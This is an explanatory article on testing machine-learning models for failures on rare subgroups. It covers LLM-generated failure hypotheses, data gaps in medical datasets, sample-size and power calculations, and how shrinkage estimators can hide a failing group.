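# Testing machine-learning models on rare subgroups when real data are scarce

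## From a suspected failure to a test on data

Machine-learning models learn to make predictions from examples with known answers, called labels, such as whether a patient died within ten years or whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. Before training, developers set aside some labelled examples as a test set. After training, they measure the model's accuracy, which is the share of test examples where its prediction matches the label. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set is the usual evidence that a model works.

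Overall accuracy is an average that weights each group by its size. Suppose that 4% of the patients in a test set are over 85, and that a model is right for 60% of them and for 90% of everybody else. Its overall accuracy is 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.888. If it did as well on the oldest patients as on the others, its accuracy would be 0.900. A shortfall of 30 points for one group therefore lowers the average by 1.2 points, which few readers would notice.

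A subgroup, which many papers call a "slice", is a part of the population defined by a stated rule, such as patients over 85. A subgroup defined by a combination of attributes, such as age, sex and ethnicity, is intersectional and usually smaller. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) named the problem of unrecognised subgroups "hidden stratification" and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients.

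Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 on 22,281 test images. When they split the images by recorded attributes (sex, age, race, body mass, the angle of the picture and other findings), accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They then used an algorithm to cluster the images by their features and the model's predictions. Accuracy was only 0.61 in one cluster, where the model called almost every heart enlarged, including 98% of the normal ones. Some of that gap comes from the clustering method, since grouping images by a model's predictions tends to put its positive predictions together, whether right or wrong. The model also missed 53% of the enlarged hearts across the whole test set, but its overall accuracy was still high because most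 of the hearts were normal.

Clustering can find groups that nobody had in mind. A doctor or developer may also start from a suspicion about a particular group. Stated precisely, that suspicion is a failure hypothesis: the model performs worse on a named subgroup than it does overall. Testing the hypothesis takes several steps.

### How SMART Testing works

*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) introduced SMART Testing, a system that automates all of these steps for data in tables. A user supplies a trained model, a table with one row per person, and an optional sentence about the task. The software sends a large language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) the column names, the values in each column, and a summary of the records on which the trained model was right and wrong. The language model returns a list of failure hypotheses, each with a reason. For one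 healthcare dataset, it proposed that the trained model would do worse on elderly patients, because age-related illnesses complicate their cases. It also proposed patients with several other illnesses (comorbidities) and patients under conservative management, a less aggressive form of treatment.

The next step is to operationalise the hypothesis by turning it into a rule that selects records, since a word like "elderly" can't be applied directly to a table. Formally, the rule is a function *g* that returns 1 for a record *x* that meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and the subgroup is the set of records with *g*(*x*) = 1. "Elderly", for example, became age ≥ 72. SMART can take such a cut-off from the language model, which suggests a plausible number, or from the data. The full system uses the data. It fits a decision tree, a model that sorts records by yes-or-no questions, and looks for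 the cut-off with the largest accuracy gap between the two sides, within limits on group size.

A cut-off chosen to maximise the gap on one set of records will tend to overstate that gap, so a fair test needs records that were not used to choose the cut-off. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies the same condition to automatic tools for finding failing subgroups, treating them as potential sources of candidates provided that proposing groups from observed errors is kept separate from validating them. This is difficult for a rare subgroup because the few available records must be divided between the two steps.

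A rule can also match no rows in the data. In the prompts and replies that Rauba and colleagues print for a dataset of Open University students, the language model translated "lower socioeconomic backgrounds" into the deprivation band "0-30%". The column holds bands ten points wide, such as "0-10%" and "20-30%", so the rule matches no student. When a rule returns no rows, SMART prompts the language model for another group until one matches. This keeps the program running, but the group tested may no longer be the one in the hypothesis. It also hides subgroups that have no members in the data, just as it hides misspelt ones.

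The software then tests each hypothesis on the data, a step called "self-falsification". It computes the model's accuracy on the selected records, compares it with the overall accuracy, and runs a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the model's expected loss, a measure of its average error, is the same in the subgroup as in the whole dataset (μ_S = μ_D). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The software keeps the hypotheses with a p-value below a preset level, such as 0.05, and ranks them.

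| The model does worse on | Rule | Accuracy gap | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elderly patients | age ≥ 72 | 0.194 | 0.000 | supported |
| patients with multiple comorbidities | comorbidities ≥ 2 | 0.027 | 0.900 | not supported |
| patients under conservative management | conservative management = 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | supported |

Age and comorbidity were equally reasonable guesses, and GPT-4 gave much the same reason for both, but the test results differed. Accuracy for patients aged 72 or over differed from the average by 19.4 points. For patients with two or more comorbidities, the gap was 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.90, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nine times in ten. A verdict of "not supported" doesn't show that the model is fine for these patients. A test on few records can easily miss a real failure, and the example doesn't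 include the group sizes needed to judge whether this test could have found one.

Last, the language model writes a report. Rauba and colleagues reproduce one for a US prostate cancer dataset. In it, a 9-point gap from average accuracy was significant for the 1,456 patients under conservative management but not for the 94 patients with a Gleason score of 4 (the score grades how aggressive a tumour is). Accuracy for those 94 patients was above average, but the test does not distinguish better from worse. A gap of one point counted as support for the hypothesis about patients with low levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, because 7,749 patients matched the rule. The written recommendations warn of "decreased performance" for the Gleason group and for patients with more than two comorbidities, although the report's own table marks both hypotheses as unsupported.

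### Comparison with searches that ignore context

Older tools for finding failing subgroups use only the values in the table, not the meaning of the columns. For example, SliceFinder searches for combinations of column values with high error, and SliceLine uses linear algebra to search such combinations at scale. These tools check many groups, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. SMART checks a short list of groups for which a language model can give a reason to suspect the model fails.

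Rauba and colleagues compared SMART with five of these tools. To measure missed failures, they needed a model whose failures they knew, so they simulated records on reoffending with five columns (gender, race, age, income and education) and trained a model on them. They replaced some of the model's predictions with random guesses in one, two or three of five subgroups. The false negative rate is the share of affected subgroups that a tool did not report, averaged over 20 runs.

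| Tool | One spoiled subgroup | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| DivExplorer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| SliceLine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| pysubgroup | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Autostrat | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

SMART missed the fewest spoiled subgroups at every level, though it still missed more than a third of them when there were three. The test also favored SMART because it used gender, race, age, income and education. Any auditor would try these attributes first, and a language model hardly needs the data to name them.

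The results on false alarms are open to the same doubt. In one experiment, the columns had names such as rainfall and season, and the outcome, loan default, was random, so no model could do reliably better or worse on any subgroup. Three of the search tools nevertheless reported 20 failing subgroups, the most that the experiment allowed. Autostrat reported one, and SMART reported none. SMART has a preliminary step in which the language model is used to assess whether the columns could plausibly bear on the outcome, and it is sensible to answer no for rainfall and loan default. But a system that relies on plausibility in this way would also miss a real failure in a column whose name gives no hint of it. In another experiment, on two prostate cancer datasets, Rauba and colleagues replaced the column names with labels like "feature_4", and the subgroups SMART found then had smaller accuracy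 gaps.

### What the check on data contributes

In an ablation, Rauba and colleagues removed the self-falsification step to see what it contributed. They compared the top subgroup from each version by measuring its accuracy gap on patients whose data neither version had used in its search. On UK prostate cancer data with a logistic regression model, the gap was 0.37 for the full system and 0.17 without the step. With XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, it was 0.26 and 0.09. A second set of logistic regression runs, with GPT-4, gave 0.40 and 0.10.

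The version without the check did worse than three of the five tools that ignore context. On the same logistic regression model, its top subgroup had a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for SliceLine, 0.24 for Autostrat and 0.23 for pysubgroup. The language model's guesses were therefore of modest value until the system checked them against data. The full system's gap was 0.37, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the significance test alone, because the full system also sets its cut-offs from the data, while the reduced one takes them from the language model.

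Testing on data can also correct for a language model's bias. In another simulation, the researchers corrupted a model's predictions for a share of either Black or white people and recorded which group SMART ranked first. With 1% of the group's predictions corrupted, SMART ranked the right group first about 78% of the time and the wrong one about 15%. With 5% corrupted, it ranked the right group first 98% of the time, whichever group the researchers had chosen.

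Testing suspected failures this way requires enough records. When Rauba and colleagues shrank the training data in the UK prostate cancer experiment, the version without the self-falsification check found more subgroups with significant gaps than the full system did, and they suggest leaving the check out when samples are small. That is a sound way to list possible failures but a poor way to confirm them. The researchers could still test each unchecked hypothesis afterwards on separate patients, but a team with only a small dataset has no such patients and would be left with plausible, untested hypotheses about its model.

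Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and a more recent experiment tested how well one could find a model's flaws without patient data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from an international trial of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra could send made-up patients to a model and see the predictions, but it saw no patient records. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 runs in which the flaw was a subgroup whose risk the model understated. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check against the models, 60% failed a check set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15% described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. A script that the researchers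 wrote knowing which kinds of flaw to look for found all 24 flaws.

The same language model listed surprising relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of characteristics. Of those that first passed a check on the training data, 33% held. Querying a model can show that it treats a subgroup differently, but determining whether the difference is an error requires labelled examples of what happened to real people in that subgroup.

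### Four ways the data can block a test

Rauba and colleagues estimate that generating 100 hypotheses costs less than 50 cents. They assume that data exist to test the hypotheses, but add that where data are missing, the hypotheses could guide new data collection. They list small datasets as a limitation of SMART and suggest targeted collection and synthetic data as remedies for future work. Targeted collection means gathering or labelling real examples from the subgroup. Synthetic data are artificial examples produced by a generator, which is a model or simulator. With labels attached, they can serve as a synthetic test set.

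The right remedy depends on what is missing. The dataset may have no column for the attribute. It may have the column but no records that match the rule, or too few. Or the matching records may lack reliable labels. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) reviewed six open datasets of echocardiograms (ultrasound recordings of the heart) in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, and all four problems occur among them.

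Some datasets lack the column needed to identify a subgroup. Two of the six datasets, EchoNet-Dynamic and Unity, record no race or ethnicity, and a third, CAMUS, came with no demographic information. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of the medical AI devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity. People from the subgroup may well be in the data even though testers can't select them, and in that case the easiest remedy is to recover the attribute. Feeney and colleagues did this for MIMIC-IV-ECHO by linking each scan to the patient's hospital record.

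When there is no record to link, people can label membership by hand, and software can reduce the work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Its algorithm chose which examples an annotator should look at, and for several subgroups it identified members with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available membership labels. Images have no columns, so *GH-ESD* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no rule with a score for how strongly each item matches the hypothesis, and tests whether errors become more likely as the score rises.

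Clustering is another option, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for exposing subgroups when the information that would define them is incomplete or absent. However, a cluster may not match the group in the hypothesis. Bissoto and colleagues could describe one of their 15 clusters only as "unknown" and several others only in part. A generator fitted to the same table cannot make up for a missing column, because it has no data from which to learn how patients of a given ethnicity differ. If nobody can recover the attribute, the remaining option is to collect new examples and record it.

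When a subgroup is empty, the rule that defines it should be checked first, as the "0-30%" band shows. If the rule is right, the dataset has no such patients. TMED-2, a dataset for detecting aortic stenosis (a narrowing of one of the heart's valves), records no American Indian or Pacific Islander patients among its labelled scans. Across the datasets that report race, each of these groups makes up less than 2% of patients. Feeney and colleagues conclude that sampling more patients at random would add little, and recommend that researchers actively recruit from the missing groups. Synthetic examples are possible here only if the knowledge in them comes from elsewhere, such as a simulator that encodes medical facts or a generator trained on other data. A generator trained only on TMED-2 would have no data on these patients, so its examples of them would be guesses that could not be checked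 against TMED-2.

When only a few records match, the test can run, but its result may be too uncertain to be useful. TMED-2 has three predefined test sets, containing five, four and four scans of Black patients. Feeney and colleagues ran a published model on them and computed its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the different grades of disease. For Black patients, the three results were 33%, 83% and 67%, and the 95% interval around their average covered every possible value, from 0 to 100%. For white patients, who had 100 or more scans in each test set, the interval was 63% to 84%.

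Both remedies apply to this obstacle. Researchers can collect or label more members of the subgroup, and how many they need depends on the size of the failure they want to detect. They can also enlarge the group with a generator, as Rauba and colleagues suggest for subgroups too small to test. Here the generator has at least some real members to learn from, and researchers can use those few records to check, though only weakly, whether the artificial patients resemble the real ones.

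Unreliable labels can make a test misleading however many records it includes. Software extracted the labels for the largest public collections of chest X-rays from radiologists' written reports, and it makes mistakes with negation and uncertainty. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) show an X-ray that was labeled "pneumonia" because its report ended "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Two board-certified radiologists who reviewed a sample of images for the paper disagreed substantially with the public labels. If such mistakes are more common in one subgroup than in others, a sound model will appear to fail on that subgroup, and a model that has learned to repeat the mistakes will appear to succeed.

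Rafferty and Rajan recommend that experts validate a representative subset, since relabelling everything is impractical. To test a single failure hypothesis, experts need to check only the subgroup's records and a sample of the rest for comparison. Synthetic data help only if their labels come from a better source than the existing labels. A generator trained on faulty labels will reproduce the faults, whereas a simulator can start with a chosen diagnosis and build the example around it.

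Labelling or relabelling existing data can also be a form of targeted collection, and it requires no new patients. The labelled part of TMED-2 includes only two dozen Black patients, too few to test a model on. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has no diagnostic labels, but about 760 of its 4,579 patients are Black. If a cardiologist graded those patients' scans for aortic stenosis, the subgroup would be large enough to test.

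## How many real examples a subgroup test needs

Two dozen patients are too few to test a model on, and 760 are usually enough. The minimum lies somewhere between them and depends mainly on the size of the failure the tester hopes to find.

### The standard error of a subgroup's accuracy

Give each test example a score of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong. If the model's true accuracy in the subgroup is *p*, the average score is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², and this simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The total score of *n* independent examples has a variance *n* times as large. Dividing the total by *n* gives the measured accuracy and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

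SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For a true accuracy of 90% and 25 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/25) = 0.06, so the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. With 100 examples it is about ±6 points, and with 400 it is about ±3.

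A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The simplest version is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated with the measured accuracy in place of *p*. It works badly for small groups with high accuracy. If a model is right on 23 of 25 examples, the simple interval runs from 81% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 75% to 98%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for testing medical imaging models on subgroups, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and lets the user set a minimum group size, skipping any smaller group.

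### Statistical power

An interval describes the result of a test that has already been run. Before collecting data, a tester needs to know the test's statistical power, the probability that it will detect a failure of a given size if the failure is real.

Suppose that a model's overall accuracy is 90%, measured on so many records that its own error is negligible, and that its accuracy in one subgroup is really 80%. A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the subgroup's measured accuracy lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 90%. If the model were no worse on the subgroup, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1)/√*n* = 0.3/√*n*. The true accuracy is 80%, however, so the measurements will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 0.4/√*n*. For 80% of them to fall below the cut-off, the cut-off must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above 80%. The two distances together have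 to span the gap of 10 points:

1.96 × 0.3/√*n* + 0.84 × 0.4/√*n* = 0.10

This gives √*n* ≈ 9.25 and *n* ≈ 86. With 25 examples, the same test would detect the failure about 40% of the time. A tester who looks only for worse performance can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and needs 69 examples.

Audits usually test more than one hypothesis. If a tester checks 50 subgroups at the 5% level and the model has no failures, two or three of the checks will still produce false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.1%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 3.29, and the required number of examples from 86 to 176. With 86 examples, the corrected test would have a power of only 44%.

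Finding these examples in a random sample requires checking many more records. If the subgroup makes up 0.5% of the population, finding each member takes 200 records on average.

| True accuracy in the subgroup (90% overall) | Examples, one test | Examples, 50 tests | Random records, one test | Random records, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 664 | 63,200 | 132,800 |
| 80% | 86 | 176 | 17,200 | 35,200 |
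| 70% | 24 | 48 | 4,800 | 9,600 |

The figures in the bottom row are rough, because the normal approximation behind the formula is poor for so few examples. The record counts are averages, so a random sample of 17,200 records has about an even chance of containing fewer than 86 members of the subgroup. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of getting 86 needs more than 20,000 records.

The number of examples needed depends far more on the size of the failure than on the number of hypotheses. Moving from a 10-point shortfall to a 5-point one nearly quadruples the number of examples, while going from 50 tests to 500 raises it only from 176 to 227. Rauba and colleagues correctly argue that a short list of well-chosen hypotheses preserves power, but cutting the list from 50 to 10 reduces the number of examples by only about a fifth, from 176 to 139.

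Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses both the Bonferroni correction and Holm's, which is slightly less strict but gives the same protection against false alarms. With 50 tests, Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on. Comparing every pair among 32 subgroups would take 496 tests, so the toolbox compares each subgroup only once, with people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men of 25 or over, leaving out younger men and older women.

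Even a well-powered test can detect a difference that does not come from a flaw in the model. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer classifier, its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because cancer was more common in some than in others. They found no significant differences in AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it.

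### When a test finds no mistakes

When the model gets every example in the subgroup right, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean perfect certainty, so the tester needs another calculation. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 10% and 30 examples, this is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Getting all 30 right therefore rules out a failure rate of 10% at the 5% level, but not one of 9%. In general, *n* correct answers with no failures rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at the same level, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 examples.

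Sample size matters most for models that are very accurate overall. If a model errs on 1% of all cases but 5% of cases in one subgroup, it would still make no errors on 30 examples from that subgroup about a fifth of the time. For tiny groups, an error-free result is very weak evidence that the model works well. A model that correctly graded all five scans of Black patients in the largest of the TMED-2 test samples could still have a failure rate of 45%.

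### Why the usable sample is smaller than the dataset

Each attribute added to a subgroup's definition divides the data further. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 of the women are over 80, and only 6 of the women over 80 are Hispanic. Splitting the patients by gender, four age bands and four categories of race and ethnicity makes 32 subgroups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients. With 6 patients and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 12 percentage points.

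Many performance measures depend on only some of a subgroup's members. The false negative rate, for example, is the share of people with a condition whom the model misses. If one member in ten has the condition, a tester who needs 86 people with it must find about 860 members. If the subgroup is 0.5% of the population, that takes about 172,000 random records.

The formulas above also assume that the examples are independent. Ten recordings of one speaker provide less information than one recording from each of ten speakers, because a speech recogniser that does badly on one recording of a person's voice is likely to do badly on the others. If each person contributes *m* records, and the results for two records from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what the formula gives. Dividing the number of records by this factor gives the equivalent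 number of independent records.

Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a well-known dataset for comparing speech recognisers on Black and white speakers. It has 4,282 snippets of audio from just 105 people, or about 41 each. If the correlation between snippets from the same speaker were 0.2, a value chosen here only for illustration, the factor would be about 9 and the snippets would be equivalent to about 480 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to 105. When Herlihy and colleagues treated all the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence (p < 0.001) that race and gender had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate ones. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first, though the evidence for separate effects remained.

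Averaging by person is a simple safeguard. Another is to keep only one record per person, as Sutariya and Petersen did with chest X-rays. Both give a smaller sample size, which better reflects the number of independent examples.

### Borrowing information from other groups

A team that can't find 86 members of a subgroup may still have thousands of records from other people. If a model is right for about 80% of patients in each of 31 groups, its accuracy in the 32nd is probably close to 80%. Statisticians call using data from other groups in this way "pooling" or "borrowing strength".

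Using only the group's own records gives an estimate with no bias but a large sampling error. Using the overall average for every group gives a small sampling error, but the estimate is biased for any group that differs from the average. Shrinkage is a compromise between these extremes, a weighted average of the two:

estimate = *w* × (group's own accuracy) + (1 − *w*) × (average accuracy)

*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*)

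Here σ² is the variance of a single example's score, which for accuracy is *p*(1 − *p*), and τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups. The weight *w* minimizes the expected squared error, which has two parts. Sampling error in the group's own accuracy contributes *w*²σ²/*n*, and the difference between the group's true accuracy and the average contributes (1 − *w*)²τ². Their sum is smallest when *w*σ²/*n* = (1 − *w*)τ², and solving for *w* gives the formula. The estimate stays close to the group's own accuracy when the group is large, but moves most of the way to the average when the group is small, and further when true accuracies vary little across groups.

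τ is not known in advance, but it can be estimated from the data. The measured accuracies vary because of both real differences and sampling error, so subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measurements gives an estimate of τ². This approach is called empirical Bayes. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply it to estimates of how much individual schools raise test scores in one North Carolina district. They estimate that shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 24% for elementary schools and by 55% for middle schools, where a few very noisy estimates had inflated the error.

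Several methods refine this idea for testing machine-learning models. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit a second model, called an evaluation model, to the tested model's scores for everyone in the test set. The evaluation model describes how those scores depend on a person's true outcome, demographic group and other characteristics, such as blood pressure. The researchers then use it to simulate many scores for each subgroup and calculate measures such as AUC from the simulated scores.

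They tried this on a simulated population of five million people, built from American health survey statistics, for which they knew the right answers. Using samples of up to 10,000 people, they compared estimates from several evaluation models with estimates from each subgroup's own records. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one evaluation model was more accurate, with the largest gains for the smallest subgroups. But the choice of evaluation model mattered a great deal. Where age and race had a combined effect on the scores, an evaluation model that allowed only separate effects gave AUC estimates with much larger errors than those from the subgroup's own records.

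Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well an evaluation model predicts held-out scores from each subgroup, and relying instead on the subgroup's own records if it predicts badly. In their simulation, the check detected the bad model. But it needs held-out records from the subgroup, so it works least well for the smallest subgroups.

Their confidence intervals were often too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and these are the shares for AUC in the most complex simulation and in a dataset of diabetes patients:

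| Basis of the interval | Simulated population | Diabetes patients |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup's own records | 92% | 95% |
| Evaluation model with demographics only | 46% | 22% |
| Demographics and clinical data | 54% | 87% |
| The same, with combined effects of pairs of attributes | 87% | 89% |

Miller and colleagues call the overconfidence slight, which is fair for the best evaluation model but not for the others. A narrow interval that excludes the true value half the time is worse than a wide one, because a tester may trust it and dismiss a real failure.

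Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure directly. Their method, structured regression, predicts each subgroup's accuracy from indicators for its age band, sex and race, a few clinical averages, and a separate indicator for the subgroup as a whole. A penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns each subgroup's own measured accuracy, and with a very large one it returns the same value for every subgroup.

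To measure the gain, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as a reference set and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from it. Structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than the subgroups' own records did, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer, and was also more accurate than model-based metrics. Two simple shrinkage estimators, including the empirical Bayes formula above, did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinkage itself rather than from the details of the regression.

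Structured regression has the advantage of producing usable confidence intervals. They contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more examples. Even so, the intervals for the false negative rate were too wide for the researchers to detect any differences between groups. They concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model worked equally well for every group.

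*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds the structure of intersectional groups into the shrinkage. It models a subgroup's expected error rate as the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute (such as being a woman or being over 64), and an effect for the particular combination. Each kind of effect has its own τ. SureMap chooses these values by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the error of the final answer from the same data, so none of the scarce records have to be set aside.

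SureMap can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model, needing only their group averages and counts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on California census data to predict income, then estimated its error for combinations of race, sex and age in each of 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap halved the average error of these estimates in a typical state, compared with using each group's own records, and improved the estimates in all but two. In a speech recognition experiment, it reduced the estimation error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Halving the error would normally take four times as much data. But the researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full dataset, because they had no reliable reference values for them, so the results don't cover the rarest groups, where a tester would most want help.

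*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines shrinkage with prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions on unlabelled records to make an estimate from labelled ones more precise. It shrinks each group's estimate towards the average prediction for that group instead of towards an overall mean. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the mean squared error was 0.0243 with labelled reviews alone, 0.0106 with a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, and 0.0085 with shrinkage added. With a predictor trained further for the task, the last two errors fell to 0.0063 and 0.0033. The combined method was more accurate than labels alone for 71% of groups with the first predictor and 81% with the second.

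*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing (2026)* presents a method, developed for international school tests, that estimates from the data how much information groups should borrow from one another. Its main example has 234 groups, each a combination of country and immigration status, with between 2 and more than 30,000 pupils per group.

### How pooling hides an exceptional group

All these methods reduce the average error across many groups, but a test of a failure hypothesis concerns one group, which is suspected because it may be unlike the rest.

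For a model with an average accuracy of 80%, σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If true accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points (τ = 0.05), then for a group with 20 examples, σ²/*n* is 0.008 and the weight on the group's own data is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.008) ≈ 0.24. If the model's true accuracy in this group is 60%, the estimate will show an average shortfall of about 5 points instead of 20.

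| Examples from the group | Weight on its own data | Average apparent size of a 20-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 0.24 | 4.8 points |
| 64 | 0.50 | 10 points |
| 200 | 0.76 | 15 points |

Confidence intervals don't solve the problem if they rest on the same assumptions. If the true accuracy is 60%, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 58% chance of flagging this group, because it does so whenever the model gets 12 or fewer of the 20 examples right. The empirical Bayes interval around the shrunken estimate excludes 80% only if the model gets 8 or fewer right, which has a 6% chance of happening at the same true accuracy.

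Hull and Kolesár prove that shrinkage increases a group's expected squared error exactly when |*z*| > √(2 + σ²/(*n*τ²)), where *z* is the distance between the group's true value and the average, in units of τ. In the example, the threshold is √(2 + 3.2) ≈ 2.3, or about 11 points of accuracy. If the true accuracies follow a normal distribution, about 98% of groups lie within 11 points of the average, and shrinkage reduces their expected error. It increases the expected error for the remaining groups, which include the severe failures that an audit is meant to find.

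Shrinking estimates toward the mean hides a failure most when only one group fails. Suppose a model is equally accurate in 31 groups and 20 points worse in the 32nd. The standard deviation across the 32 groups is then only 3.5 points, because a single outlier adds little. With 20 examples from the failing group, the weight on that group's own result falls to 0.13, and its estimated accuracy is on average only about 2.5 points below the mean.

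More elaborate methods reduce the problem in some cases. If a model does badly on all older patients, a method with a separate effect for age can learn this from the 620 women over 80 in the diabetes data and lower its estimate for the 6 who are Hispanic. If the model fails only on older Hispanic women, those 6 records are the only evidence, and any of these methods will give them little weight. In the speech data, structured regression pulled the highest error rate, for Black men, and the lowest, for white women, towards the middle. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is.

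The simple formula also assumes that true performance varies as much among small groups as among large ones, which there is reason to doubt. Hull and Kolesár found that low-performing middle schools had noisier estimates than others. Something similar is likely in machine learning, since a group that is rare in the test data is often rare in the training data too, which may make the model do worse on it. The formula would then shrink estimates most for the groups most likely to be unusual.

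### When pooling gives the better estimate

The case for pooling is strongest when a group is singled out only because it had the worst result of many. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in all 32 groups and each group has 20 test examples. On average, the worst-looking group will have 12 correct answers out of 20, so it will appear to be 20 points below the others' true accuracy even though the model performs equally well on it. Shrinkage corrects for this exaggeration. If true accuracies vary by 5 points, as in the earlier example, a group that measures 20 points below the mean has a true accuracy that is, on average, about 5 points below it.

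Shrinkage therefore gives a good estimate of how poorly a model probably performs on a group when a poor result is the only reason to suspect a problem. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups (2025)* studies groups selected this way and finds that empirical Bayes shrinkage helps most when the true differences are small compared with the noise. Clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation (2026)* reports that a trial typically examines 10 to 30 subgroups, that readers tend to over-interpret the extreme results, and that regulatory guidance and the statistical literature have both proposed shrinkage to improve the estimates.

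Pooling is also the better choice when a report covers many groups and aims to be close to the truth for most of them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the amount of pooling should suit the purpose of the analysis, because a setting that minimises average error can hide errors for a small subgroup.

When a tester hypothesizes in advance that a model will fail on a particular group, the tester has a reason to think that group is unlike the others, and the shrinkage formula doesn't account for that reason. Hull and Kolesár advise that researchers who want the effect of one particular teacher don't need empirical Bayes and can use the ordinary estimate. Similarly, a tester can report a named subgroup's own accuracy with a Wilson interval, which will be wide if the group is small. The tester can also report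 a pooled estimate, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that the model works well on the group when few of the records behind it come from that group. In the example with τ = 0.05, it takes 64 examples for the group's own data to count for half of the estimate, and 256 for four-fifths.

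## Choosing which real examples to collect or label

Two tests that need the same number of examples can differ greatly in cost, depending on how the tester gets the examples. In the cheapest case, a dataset already includes the subgroup's members and records the relevant attribute, and only their labels are missing. The tester then needs only one label per example, as would be the case for the Black patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO.

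If the dataset doesn't record the attribute that defines the subgroup, somebody has to check records to find members. If the subgroup makes up a share *r* of the records, a check costs *s*, and a label costs *l*, then finding and labelling one member costs *s*/*r* + *l* on average. For a subgroup of 1% this is 100*s* + *l*, so the search costs more than the labelling unless a label costs at least 100 times as much as a check.

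Recruiting new people is usually the most expensive option. For a group missing from the data, such as American Indian patients in TMED-2, a tester has to find patients, get their consent and scan them before a cardiologist can grade the images.

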